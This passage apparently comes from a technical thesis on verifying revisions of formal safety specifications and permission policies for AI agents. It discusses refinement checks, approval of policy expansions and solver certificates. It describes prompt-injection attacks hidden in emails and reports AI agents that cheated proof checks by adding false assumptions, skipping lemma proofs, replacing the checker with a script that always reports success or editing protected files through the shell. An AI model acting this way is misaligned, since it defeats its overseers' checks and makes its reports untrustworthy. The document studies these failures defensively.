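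They must also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved under it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε = 1 in 100,000, the probability that the model is wrong at some point in the year could be up to 0.36%. Because this is more than 0.1%, a calculated risk of 0.08% would not show that the plan meets the 0.1% limit.

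The newly allowed plans deserve more suspicion than an average plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. An agent that searches for the best plan the new specification allows may therefore find plans whose risks the new model underestimates. Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still badly wrong about rare dangerous situations.

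### Actions the old version had no words for

A revised model may describe things that the agent could not do before. Suppose that new office software lets the agent create guest accounts for outsiders, who can then read every file. The new model records the accounts in a variable called guests, and the new specification permits this action:

```
AddGuest ≜ guests′ = guests + 1
           ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨backedUp, approved, deleted⟩
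```

Version 1 has no variable for guest accounts, so under the refinement mapping the action leaves version 1's state unchanged. TLA+ treats the action as a stuttering step, and the revision passes. In Event-B the revision would pass because the action refines skip, as happened with the revision that let the agent email files to outsiders.

Boiten's *Introducing extra operations in refinement* distinguishes several ways to add actions, including internal actions and extensions of a system's interface. A guest account extends the interface, so a safety check should not treat it as an internal action. Boiten also shows that refining skip is incompatible with refinement relations based on what a process can refuse, such as the stricter comparison in the FDR manual.

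Developers can fix this by having the old version forbid every agent action it doesn't list. In TLA+, they can give both versions a variable `act` that records the agent's latest action, and map it to itself. In version 1, Backup₁ sets `act` to "backup", Delete₁ sets it to "delete", and no other step may change it. If AddGuest sets `act` to "addGuest", no step of version 1 matches AddGuest, not even a stuttering step, so the check fails and gives the creation of a guest account as the counterexample. Approvals still pass because they leave `act` unchanged.

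A list of action names won't reveal that an old action has gained new powers. If "backup" can now send a copy to any server, including an outsider's, `act` still has the value "backup". The old version should therefore also specify which arguments each action may take and which variables it may change, and treat all other variables as fixed. This will cause false alarms. If a revision adds a harmless counter for log entries, for example, a person will have to exempt it. But an oversight will then delay a harmless revision instead of letting a new capability through, as it does under the usual rules.

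### Separating the environment from the rules

An assume-guarantee contract divides a specification into assumptions about the environment and a guarantee that the system must provide when they hold. In Benveniste and colleagues' formulation, one contract dominates another when it relaxes the assumptions and strengthens the promises. If A and G are the sets of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions and the guarantee, Incer and colleagues write the condition for the new contract to refine the old as

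A_old ⊆ A_new and G_new ⊆ G_old.

The new version must work in every environment where the old one did, and guarantee at least as much.

Suppose the old office contract assumes that the storage service never loses a copy it has confirmed, and guarantees that no file is lost. A new contract also assumes that every scheduled copy finishes. The new contract allows fewer environments, so it does not refine the old one, and the reviewer can see that an assumption caused the failure. Benveniste and colleagues describe a control unit with a monitor that shuts the system down if the unit fails. The combined contract assumes that the two never both fail. A replacement that worked only when neither had failed would not refine it.

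The condition on G doesn't isolate the rules, however. A contract requires nothing when its assumptions are false, so Incer and colleagues put it into a canonical form whose guarantee includes every behaviour outside the assumptions. If H is the set of behaviours that satisfy the rules as written, then G = H ∪ ¬A. Adding an assumption makes ¬A larger and can therefore loosen G even if nobody has touched the rules. Developers can separate the two changes by using H instead. Contract refinement is then equivalent to these two checks:

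- A_old ⊆ A_new: the new version assumes no more than the old one.
- A_old ∩ H_new ⊆ H_old: wherever the old assumptions hold, the new rules allow nothing that the old rules forbade.

The first check concerns only the environment. The second always passes if the rules haven't changed.

This separation works only for assumptions that someone has written down. If both contracts use backedUp without defining it, changing its meaning leaves them identical, so both checks pass. If the old contract includes the assumption backedUp ⇔ c and the new one includes backedUp ⇔ s, the first check fails and the second passes, which correctly shows that the loosening comes from the definition.

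Benveniste and colleagues also separate the variables that a system controls from those that its environment controls, and allow a system to make promises only about its own. Another problem with the office's new definition is that it lets the agent satisfy the condition for deletion with a single call. The agent can schedule a copy itself, whereas the copy's arrival at the second site depends on the storage service. A report that listed who controls each condition before and after a revision would draw attention to this change.

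Even a complete contract cannot show whether a new assumption is true. The first check would fail even if the office has bought storage that finishes every scheduled copy. The change from 0.2% to 0.08% is also hard to express in such a contract, because a single behaviour doesn't satisfy or violate a probability.

### Revising models after deployment

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to be wrong some of the time. They suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. In their self-driving car example, the backup has a more restricted specification and a model that makes weaker assumptions about the road. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. That would be a natural time to introduce a revised model, but verifying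 the system against the new model doesn't show which plans the old model would have forbidden.

The same gap appears in proposals for systems that keep learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests re-evaluating the specification whenever an agent updates its model. If the margin by which the agent satisfies the specification becomes too small, the verifier can request more data or refine the model. This would respond to an update that makes a plan look more dangerous, but not to one that wrongly lowers a plan's estimated risk from 0.2% to 0.08%, because that increases the margin. If developers refine a model only when it rules something out, they will tend to correct its overestimates of risk but not its underestimates.

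In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish adapting a model from renewing the assurance that depended on it, and warn that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe. A new dynamics model can invalidate safety margins, and a changed cost measure can invalidate the ranking of plans. They recommend testing each update on a fixed set of ordinary and difficult scenarios, then running it without full authority while keeping the old version ready to restore. They find little direct evidence that anyone can automatically recertify a system whose world model is continuously updated.

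ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to build tools that would make such revisions easier to check. Its *funded projects* page describes teams designing languages in which developers can keep world models, specifications and proof certificates under version control. Ammann explains that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building these tools, partly because general AI systems had improved faster than expected. The planned toolkit would recheck only what a change affects, and its interfaces would help people update models, specifications and guarantees together.

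It would also merge changes by their meaning. Suppose one developer redefines "backed up" as "scheduled" while another removes a rule that a copy must exist at the second site, believing that the old definition makes it redundant. The edits are in different places, so an ordinary text merge finds no conflict. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they allow the agent to delete the only copy of a file. Ammann wants a merge conflict to identify the constraint that the changes violate. For that to work here, someone would first have to store the constraint "never delete the only copy" separately, in terms that don't depend on the definition of a backup. These are design goals for a programme that runs until the end of 2027, and the thesis includes no trial of them on a revised world model.

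## How should a revision that must loosen a constraint be checked?

Some good revisions fail a refinement check because they deliberately allow something the old version forbade. The old rule may have been a mistake, such as a 100-dollar limit that stops the agent from paying the office's 150-dollar internet bill. A rule may also block an action needed in an emergency. Under version 2, an agent that finds a file spreading malware at night can't delete it until somebody wakes up and approves, and it must first make a backup, which would copy the malware. Or the agent may receive a new task that the rules never covered, such as emailing invoices. Developers expect the check to fail in all these cases, but it would also fail if the revision accidentally added ten other permissions. They need a check that separates the permission they meant to add from any others.

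### Declaring the exception

A declared exception is an explicit description, E, of the actions that a revision may newly allow. The revision passes if every step the new version allows is one that the old version allowed or lies in E. For specifications that judge one action at a time, this means

N ⊆ O ∪ E,

and the solver looks for an action that satisfies New ∧ ¬Old ∧ ¬E. If E is empty, this is the ordinary refinement check.

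For version 3 of the office specification, E contains approved transfers of more than 100 and up to 200 dollars. With a for the amount and p for approval, the comparison with version 2 is

(a ≤ 100 ∨ (p ∧ a ≤ 200)) ∧ ¬(a ≤ 100) ∧ ¬(p ∧ 100 < a ≤ 200).

The first two parts leave only p ∧ 100 < a ≤ 200, which contradicts the third. No action satisfies the formula, so version 3 passes. If version 3 also mistakenly raised the limit for unapproved transfers to 120 dollars, the solver would return a counterexample, such as an unapproved transfer of 110 dollars.

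The check is only as reliable as E. If the developers had declared "all transfers up to 200 dollars", the slip would have passed, and if E contains every action, any revision passes. The query E ∧ ¬New finds actions that the exception covers but the revision doesn't allow. Here it would return an unapproved transfer of 150 dollars, a sign that E is too wide. It can't reveal this when the exception and the revision are too wide in the same way, so the person who requests the change should write E before anyone edits the rules. If a developer copies E from the semantic diff of the finished revision, the check will pass whatever the revision allows.

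For rules about sequences, developers can add E to the old version as an extra action and run an ordinary refinement check against the result. In TLA+, the old next-step relation becomes Next₂ ∨ E, and the existing tools work unchanged.

### Old steps in new states

An exceptional step can lead to a state that the old version never reached, where the old rules may have effects that nobody considered. Suppose version 2 also lets the agent make a transfer only when the account holds at least 100 dollars. No transfer exceeds 100 dollars, so the balance m never falls below zero. A separate rule has the agent move the closing balance into the office's savings account every evening.

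Version 3 raises the limit for approved transfers to 200 dollars but leaves the required balance unchanged. With 150 dollars in the account, the agent makes an approved transfer of 200, which leaves −50. That evening it moves −50 dollars into savings, which takes 50 dollars out. The check with a declared exception passes, because the transfer lies in E and the old rules always allowed the evening step. But no behaviour of the old version took money out of savings.

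The developers therefore have to prove their invariants again. For the balance, the new obligation is

m ≥ 0 ∧ E ⇒ m′ ≥ 0,

where m′ is the balance after an exceptional step. It fails for m = 150 and a = 200, and requiring a ≤ m in both the exception and the new rule repairs it. The proofs for the old steps remain valid, since they cover every state in which the invariant holds.

Sometimes the exception has to break the invariant. For example, deleting an infected file that has no backup violates deleted ⇒ backedUp. The developers can weaken the invariant to deleted ⇒ backedUp ∨ infected, but they must then prove that every step preserves the weaker formula. They must also recheck anything that relied on the stronger one, such as a rule that lets the agent wipe an old server because every deleted file has a backup.

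### Retrenchment

Formal methods has a more general technique, retrenchment, for recording where two models differ. Banach and Poppleton's *Retrenchment* (1999) starts with an example from arithmetic. A design may use whole numbers of any size, but a computer can only represent them up to some limit. At that limit the design and the computer give different results, so refinement fails even if they agree everywhere else.

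Retrenchment weakens the proof obligation for refinement. Let u and v be the states of the old and new versions, with primes for the states after a step, and let i and j be the inputs. The relation G says how the states normally correspond, like a gluing invariant in Event-B. Each operation also has a within relation P, which limits the situations to compare, and a concedes relation C, which describes how the results may differ. Leaving out the operations' outputs, the obligation is

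G(u, v) ∧ P(i, j, u, v) ∧ New(v, j, v′) ⇒ ∃u′ : Old(u, i, u′) ∧ (G(u′, v′) ∨ C(u′, v′, …)).

In words, if the new version takes a step when the states correspond and P holds, the old version must be able to take a step after which the states correspond again or differ only as C describes. The dots mean that C may also refer to the inputs and the earlier states. If P requires only equal inputs and C is always false, the obligation is the same as for refinement. *Refining interfaces* (2009) notes that retrenchment permits stronger preconditions and weaker postconditions, exactly the changes that the refinement calculus rules out.

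For version 3, let u and v be the totals paid out so far under the two versions, and let G require them to be equal. Version 2 can't transfer 150 dollars, but P can pair that transfer with one of 100 dollars, the most that version 2 allows, which leaves the totals 50 dollars apart. The obligation holds if C allows version 3's total to exceed version 2's by at most 100 dollars after an approved transfer. If P instead required equal amounts, version 2 would have no matching step. P would then have to exclude the transfer, and the proof would not cover the only new action.

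*Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of both situations. The abstract model is a collection of any size, and the concrete one is a queue that holds at most ten items. When someone adds an item to a full queue, the queue reports "full" and enters an overflow state. C can describe this because the abstract model also has a step that adds an item. When someone requests an item from an empty queue, the queue reports "empty", but the abstract model has no matching step, so P has to exclude this case. New permissions in a safety specification will often be like the empty queue. For example, an old version that forbids all email has no step to pair with sending an invoice.

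The obligation covers only steps that start from corresponding states, and after a conceded step the states may no longer correspond. In the queue example, a user can reset the overflowing queue to empty while the abstract collection still holds eleven items. Step-by-step proofs from the start therefore fail, and Banach and colleagues expect developers to reason case by case. The overdraft in version 3 required a new proof of the invariant for much the same reason.

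Their study of Mondex, a smartcard for electronic money from the 1990s, shows how much a concession can matter. Each card logs its failed transfers so that the money can be recovered. It clears the log after receiving a code confirming that a central archive has a copy. The original proof assumed that different logs always have different codes, but the real card uses a hash function, under which two logs can share a code. If the archive's copy is wrong but has the right code, the card erases the only correct record and the money can't be recovered. A retrenchment can state this possibility in C, but only an analysis of the hash function can show whether it is rare enough to accept.

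Two other Mondex concessions look almost identical in the proof, which treated both transaction numbers and logs as unlimited. The limit on transaction numbers was very high, so the check had to confirm that no card would reach it in realistic use. The log was small, so the check had to ensure that no transfer could start while it was full. The formulas alone don't show which argument a concession needs.

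Critics object that retrenchment guarantees very little. If P is always false, the obligation holds between any two systems, and if C is always true, the results may differ without limit. Banach and colleagues accept this, but reply that natural language is useful even though people can babble in it. Developers write P and C down, so anyone can see how far apart the two models are. This is a good defence of a design aid whose users study each concession, but a weaker one for safety specifications, where an outsider may see only that a proof succeeded. A declared exception can also be too wide, but its check at least covers every step that the new version allows, whereas P can leave steps out. Developers who use retrenchment for a safety specification should therefore also prove that P leaves out none of the new version's steps.

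### Progent and the approval of expansions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; since revised) runs a refinement check while an AI agent is working. The system controls which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. For each update, an SMT solver determines whether the new policy allows only calls that the current one allows. If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

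In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes allowing three more tools, which is an expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, an update narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the language model to propose permission to send email, the solver labels the update an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

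The paper's formal definition also counts incomparable updates as expansions. An informal passage in the overview would leave them out, because it describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls. The formal definition is safer. Replacing permission to email Alice with permission to email a stranger would not enlarge the set, but it plainly needs approval.

The resulting guarantee is "monotonic confinement". If Aₖ is the set of calls that the policy allows after k updates, then between approved expansions

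A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

This is the chain of refinements from one version to the next, with updates arriving within a single task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as banking and managing email while attackers hide instructions in the data. Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. But the main evaluation approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The fall to 1.0% is therefore no evidence that approval works. Further tests compared different ways of handling updates:

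| Setting | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, all expansions approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, all expansions denied | slightly lower than with all approved |
| Careful reviewer checks the initial policy and all expansions | 0% |

The initial policy alone accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points, and even a perfect approver could have removed only the last 1.0. The 0% also depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer never grants unrestricted use of tools like money transfer and always rejects a malicious address. This reviewer could also correct the initial policy, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing expansions. The tests show that a good starting policy matters a great deal on this benchmark, but they don't measure how many bad expansions real people would catch.

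Attackers who know about Progent might target its policy updates. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including hidden text that told the language model to permit the tools the attack needed. Even when every expansion was approved, the attacks' success rate rose only marginally. Requiring approval for expansions could matter more with a language model that is easier to fool.

Users can also have Progent automatically approve expansions for chosen tools, such as those that read only trusted local data. This setting resembles a standing declared exception. For all other expansions, the approver has to judge the whole update. A declared exception would make that easier, because the approver could agree to "messages to Alice" and use the solver to check that the update adds nothing else.

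### Evidence in place of refinement

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that accepts updates without checking refinement. Its rules allow or refuse an agent's actions, and they change as people label past decisions right or wrong. A language model proposes edits that would fix recent mistakes. A separate program accepts the edited rules only if each is well formed and no action falls under both an allow rule and a refuse rule. Even then, a rule takes effect only when enough labelled cases support it.

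To set the threshold, Nguyen and colleagues treat a rule's error rate as unknown and initially consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s supporting cases and no contradictions, the median estimate of the error rate is

1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)),

which first falls below 5% at s = 13. One contradicting case raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51. This is a fairly weak standard, because a median of 5% leaves an even chance that the true rate is higher. The cases may also flatter the rule, since the language model may have written it to fit some of them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

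An allow rule can therefore come into force without anybody approving the new permission. VEPA's search favours edits that preserve earlier correct decisions, but an edit can still reverse some of them. In a test that mixed three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong after updates, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other methods. The 3.8% includes both wrong permissions and wrong refusals, so it doesn't show how many forbidden actions became possible. VEPA also deactivates a rule when later feedback contradicts it. If that rule was a prohibition, the policy no longer refuses the actions it covered, and a fallback such as a language model decides instead.

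VEPA can correct a mistaken prohibition, whereas a strict refinement rule would preserve it forever. Its labelled cases provide evidence about whether an action should be allowed, which comparing two versions cannot provide. A refinement check can show which actions are newly allowed, including actions that nobody has tried and the labels therefore don't cover. Because VEPA's rules use a fixed vocabulary with finitely many values, a solver could compare each update with the previous policy. A person could then consult the supporting cases when deciding whether to approve the new permissions.

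### Approved loosenings that add up

Suppose each revision raises the limit for approved transfers by 20%, and someone declares and approves the exception every time. After ten revisions, a limit of $100 has become $619. Each approval covered only a modest increase, so no one ever agreed to raise the limit sixfold.

Keeping the exceptions on record helps. If O is the original version and E₁ to Eₙ are the exceptions since then, a specification that judges single actions satisfies

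N ⊆ O ∪ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ.

A reviewer can read the whole list or compare the proposed version directly with the original, but neither method shows when to stop.

The developers need a fixed minimum, a short set of prohibitions that every version must keep. It works like the upper bounds that Zelkova uses for access policies. If M is the set of behaviours that respect these prohibitions, each version must satisfy N ⊆ M and also pass its comparison with the previous version. For single actions, if the old version lies within M, checking that E does too is enough. If the minimum forbids any transfer above 500 dollars, the first eight increases pass, but the ninth, to 516 dollars, fails even if its approver considers another 20% reasonable.

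Loosenings can also combine in ways that no single approver sees. Suppose one revision lets the agent delete infected files without a backup, while only the office's technician can mark a file as infected. A later revision lets the agent mark files, to save the technician time. Its declared exception covers only marking files, and the revision passes. Now the agent can mark any file as infected and delete the only copy. The check would catch this if it covered sequences of actions and included a minimum rule that the agent may never delete an only copy unless a person has confirmed the infection.

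Progent's generic policies can serve as such a minimum. An organisation, a developer or a user writes them by hand, and they stay fixed while the task policy changes. Progent applies them first, so if a generic rule forbids a call, no update to the task policy can permit it, even if the update is approved. When several parties contribute generic policies, Progent applies the rules of higher-priority parties first.

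Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two policies together allow only calls that the generic policy allows. Their algorithm doesn't ensure this, because when the generic policy has no rule for a call, the task's policy applies and may allow it. The fixed minimum therefore consists only of what the generic policy explicitly forbids. A generic rule that allows a call also takes precedence over the task's policy, so careless permissions in the generic policy would weaken the restrictions on every task. In the AgentDojo tests, the generic rules only allowed harmless read-only tools and forbade nothing, so the tests didn't measure how well a fixed minimum works.

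### Should tightenings take effect automatically?

Shi and colleagues call narrowing "safe, since it only removes permissions". In Progent, an attacker who manipulates an update can't use it to give the agent a new power without approval. Because narrowing is automatic, people have to review only 6% of updates, and someone who had to approve every update would probably stop reading them. Developers can also forbid a dangerous action as soon as they discover it.

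But removing a permission can cause harm when the agent needs it. Because version 2 tightened the constraint, the agent can't delete the infected file at night without waking someone. Forbidding a self-driving car to stop on the hard shoulder would also be a tightening, and could leave it in moving traffic if it broke down. An attacker might also want a tightening. Hidden text in an email could cause Progent's language model to withdraw the agent's permission to message its user, so that the agent could no longer warn them. The solver would label the update a narrowing and apply it without approval, but restoring the permission would be an expansion and would need approval.

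The Progent tests can't settle the question, because they measure whether agents complete ordinary tasks. They showed little loss on those tasks, but blocking an emergency action that the agent rarely needs would hardly affect the score. VEPA treats unnecessary refusals and unsafe permissions more evenly. Its search penalises both, and by default a refuse rule needs the same 13 supporting cases as an allow rule. As a result, even a prohibition that everyone agrees on may have to wait for 13 examples of the danger. Nguyen and colleagues let developers set the two thresholds separately, so developers could require less evidence for refusals.

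It is probably best to approve a tightening automatically only if it also preserves a protected list of actions. This is the check W ⊆ N, where W contains the sequences that legitimate work needs, with emergency actions added. It would stop a revision that took away the agent's ability to warn its user, and let most other tightenings through at once. But someone has to think of the emergencies beforehand, and will miss some. A person should therefore still review automatic tightenings after they take effect, and be able to restore the previous version quickly. Restoring it is a loosening, but its declared exception is easy to write because it contains exactly what the tightening removed. The approver then only has to decide whether the danger that prompted the tightening is worse than the harm the tightening is causing.

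## What must be trusted when a check passes?

When a refinement check fails, anyone can confirm the counterexample by evaluating both versions of the specification on it. A pass comes with no comparable evidence to inspect, so a mistake anywhere in the process can produce a false pass that looks the same as a correct one.

### What a pass depends on

| What the check relies on | One way it can fail | Remedy |
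|---|---|---|
| The parser, which reads both versions | It reads "greater than or equal to" as "greater than" | Write a second parser independently and compare the two on many inputs |
| The translation into logic | It translates a wildcard too loosely, so the old version seems to allow more than it does | Prove the translation correct, as Torlak did for SymCert |
| The mapping between versions | It sends every new state to the old version's initial state | Settle and review the mapping before running the check |
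| The solver or model checker | It reports that no counterexample exists when one does | Recheck a certificate, or repeat the run with another tool |
| The match between the formal text and its authors' intentions | The formula permits a case that the authors meant to forbid | Have people review it and test it on cases they have already judged |

These failures occur in practice. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build a set of checkers for solver results and then tested existing tools against them. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, wrongly reported that no set B can lie within {0, 1, 2, 3}, contain 0 and have four elements in B ∪ B. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. In a refinement check, the same error would hide a counterexample. Z3's maintainers closed all three of Philipp's reports within days, two of them with a fix.

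Philipp's own tools had weaknesses too. In a review of one parser that the agents had written, the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 planted errors. One of the 15 confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", which in the office specification could decide whether the agent may transfer exactly 100 dollars. The agents needed 101 more tests to catch all 18.

### How a small program can recheck a solver

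Nobody has to trust a solver that records its reasoning in a certificate. Suppose that version 1 lets the office agent delete a file only if a backup exists (b). A revision lets it delete a file that is archived (r) or mirrored (m), and the world model guarantees that archived and mirrored files both have a backup. A counterexample would have to satisfy four clauses:

1. r ∨ m: the new version allows the deletion.
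2. ¬r ∨ b: an archived file has a backup.
3. ¬m ∨ b: a mirrored file has a backup.
4. ¬b: the old version forbids the deletion.

The certificate can be as short as the list "4, 2, 3, 1". Clause 4 makes b false. Clause 2 then makes r false, clause 3 makes m false, and clause 1 can no longer be true. The solver may have tried many combinations before it found this order, but the checker only has to follow the list.

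Harder proofs need intermediate results. Philipp gives the example of the clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y, none of which fixes a value by itself. The certificate first adds x as a fifth clause, with the list "1, 2". If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true and clause 2 would require y to be false. The last step has the list "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, so clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

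For arithmetic, the certificate can give a multiplier for each inequality. When the office lowered its daily transfer limit from 500 to 400 dollars, a counterexample had to satisfy both t + a ≤ 400 and t + a > 500. The second inequality is the same as −(t + a) < −500. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the two add up to 0 < −100, which is false.

Because such a checker does no searching, it can be fast, and small enough for people to prove it correct. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking a certificate of this kind now takes less time than solving the original problem with CaDiCaL, a leading solver for problems with yes-or-no variables. Agenra's certificates, which Lean rechecks, apply the same idea to simulations.

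Even so, most developers who rely on SMT solvers don't check certificates. *Sundance* (2026), a paper on a new solver, reports that program verifiers don't check their solvers' proofs. One reason is that Z3's proofs omit details and don't cover everything Z3 can do. Philipp extended Z3 to write fuller certificates and obtained one for each of 3,726 queries from 20 programs. Checking them took about as long as the original verification. However, the programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves. The certificates also don't cover formulas about text, so they wouldn't work for rules with wildcards, like the AWS policies that Zelkova compares.

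### Valid certificates for the wrong problem

With a certificate, one must trust the checker instead of the solver, and the checker can also be faulty. Philipp found that lrat-check, an unverified checker, accepted a final step with no list of clauses, so it would confirm a "proof" that no counterexample exists even when one does. Proving a checker correct helps, but the proof may not cover the code that prints the result. An early version of one of Philipp's checkers passed verification even though two swapped commands made it print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate.

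A more awkward failure can occur even when the proof and the checker are both correct. Solvers let users add a temporary assumption, run a query and then withdraw the assumption. The Sundance solver ignored the withdrawal. It then found a contradiction that depended on the withdrawn assumption and wrote a valid proof of it, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. If developers checked the office's deletion rule and then its transfer rule in one session, an assumption left over from the first check could make the second pass. The checker must therefore read the original query itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions that still apply.

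### What TLC's pass rests on

TLC does not write a certificate. To recognise the states it has already visited, it stores a 64-bit number, called a fingerprint, for each one, because storing whole states would take too much memory. Two different states can have the same fingerprint. If TLC has visited one of them, it skips the other and may never reach the states that follow from it, so it can miss a violation in those states.

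TLC reports the probability of such a collision after each run. When McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, asked what the figure meant, Markus Kuppe, one of TLC's developers, gave the formula

d × (g − d) / 2⁶⁴,

where g is the number of states that TLC generates, including repeats, and d is the number of distinct ones. Version 2 of the office specification has about 9.8 million distinct states with ten files. Each leads to ten others on average, so TLC generates about 98 million, and the formula gives a probability of 0.005%. With twelve files it gives 3.6%, which is too high for a safety check.

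TLC reports a second estimate, based on the distance between the two closest fingerprints. *Fingerprint Collision* (Sayyad Abdi, 2019) gives a result with a calculated probability of 3.8 in 10 million and an observed one of 3.9 in 100 million. *Fingerprint collision* (Reddy, 2025) gives a calculated probability of about 1 in 80 trillion. If the figure is too high, Kuppe suggests running TLC again with a different fingerprint function, since two states that collide in one run are unlikely to collide in the next. The figure doesn't include the chance of a bug in TLC.

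Outsiders can examine more with TLAPS, because its proofs are text that anyone can read and rerun. But it relies on Z3 and other programs for the individual steps. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, a collection of theorems for AI agents to prove, Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS itself expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly.

### What a publisher would have to release

To let an outsider repeat a check, the organisation that writes the specification would have to publish:

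- both versions in a form that a program can read, with the type of each variable and every assumption in the query
- the world model that goes with each version
- the mapping between the versions, including the choice of what to observe
- the exact version of each tool, with its settings
- the certificate and a checker that can read it

The settings matter because some errors appear only under particular ones. Philipp found two optional settings under which Z3 wrongly reported that some integer division problems had no solution. TLC's settings include the number of files and the fingerprint function.

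The outsider should first generate the query from the two published versions, then confirm that the certificate refutes that query, and only then run the checker. Otherwise, they may be checking a valid proof about a different pair of versions. If the publisher used TLC, the outsider has to repeat the whole search. They can, however, choose a different fingerprint function or add another file, and so learn something they could not have learned from the original run.

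Philipp also attaches a "trust manifest" to each result, which lists every assumption behind the result, such as the correctness of parsers that have no proof. A separate program searches the code for unproved assumptions and raises an error if any is missing from the manifest. A publisher could do the same for a refinement check, so that outsiders would know which parts to question.

### How far AI systems can write the proofs

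TLAPS-Bench contains 265 theorems about 95 TLA+ specifications, mostly of real systems. Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI models on 70 of the harder ones. The models received the specification and the theorem but no hints about the proof, so they had to find the invariants themselves. Each model had three attempts at each theorem and needed only one to succeed. The table gives the results at each model's highest reasoning setting, with the cost of all attempts.

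| Model | Theorems proved, of 70 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 |

Fifteen of Sol's 31 theorems concern a single system, the FLASH protocol for keeping processors' memory caches consistent, so the best result is less broad than it looks. But Cheng and colleagues remove theorems from the test set once AI agents find them easy, so 44% is probably an underestimate for ordinary specifications.

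Only one of the 70 theorems was about refinement. It states that Wildfire, another cache protocol, obeys the memory rules of the Alpha processor. No model proved it, and Sol's best attempt covered only the case in which no processor makes a request. This is weak evidence about successive versions of a safety specification, which are usually much more alike than Wildfire and the Alpha rules.

In most failed attempts, the agent didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its lemmas to the theorem. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, make the search for invariants easier by dividing it into small questions. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant of a protocol by which several computers agree to commit or cancel a transaction, it failed in all 44 attempts. Their program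 shows the language model one bad state at a time and asks for a condition that excludes it, then discards any condition that fails a test by model checkers. For the transaction protocol, this took 171 seconds and two calls to the language model. The method found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried, and TLAPS proofs confirmed them for any number of computers.

### Proofs about an agent's policy

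*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) divides the work in a similar way for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, determines what the command did, and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. Files have labels such as "public" and "sensitive", and a copy takes the label of the original. An agent may therefore upload a public report, but not after copying a sensitive inventory into the report, even though the upload command is the same.

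The policy is written in Lean. To check it, a developer describes a bad state, such as one in which secret data has entered the agent's working memory. A language model then either writes a proof that no sequence of allowed actions leads to that state, or proposes a sequence that does. Lean checks the result. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of this kind for a policy with 24 rules, and the proofs cover action sequences of any length. These proofs are evidence that the method can work on a realistic policy, but they don't show how often the language model succeeds.

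These proofs compare a policy with a requirement, but Tether could also compare two versions of a policy. Sistla and colleagues rank one policy below another if, in every state, the first allows only actions that the second allows. The labels change in the same way under both policies, so a proof of this ranking would also prove refinement for whole sequences.

The proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate part of Tether infers these from the low-level operations a command performs, and nobody has proved this step correct. Sistla and colleagues test it with randomly generated tasks and with an AI agent that tries to get past it. Early versions overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three rounds of repairs, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

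### Why proofs need less review than specifications

If Lean or TLAPS accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether an expert, a language model or an attacker wrote it. The program checks the steps and takes no account of the author. However, someone must make sure that it checks the right theorem. Cheng and colleagues observed three ways in which agents tried to cheat:

- One added a false assumption, from which any theorem follows.
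- Another used a lemma and left out the lemma's proof.
- A third replaced TLAPS with a script that always reported success.

Cheng and colleagues keep the specification and theorems in files that agents can't edit, require a proof of every lemma, and run the final check on a clean copy of the software. Such protection needs testing too. Philipp's system blocked editing tools from changing protected files, but at first an agent could still change them with an ordinary shell command.

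No program can check a specification or a mapping against what people meant, so people have to review these whoever wrote them. Two kinds of mistake are especially dangerous because they can turn a failed refinement check into a pass. The formal new version may omit something that the revision permits, which makes the set N too small, or the formal old version may include something that was forbidden, which makes O too large. The opposite mistakes cause false alarms. Reviewers need to check each version for both omissions and wrong inclusions, because the new version will be the old version at the next revision.

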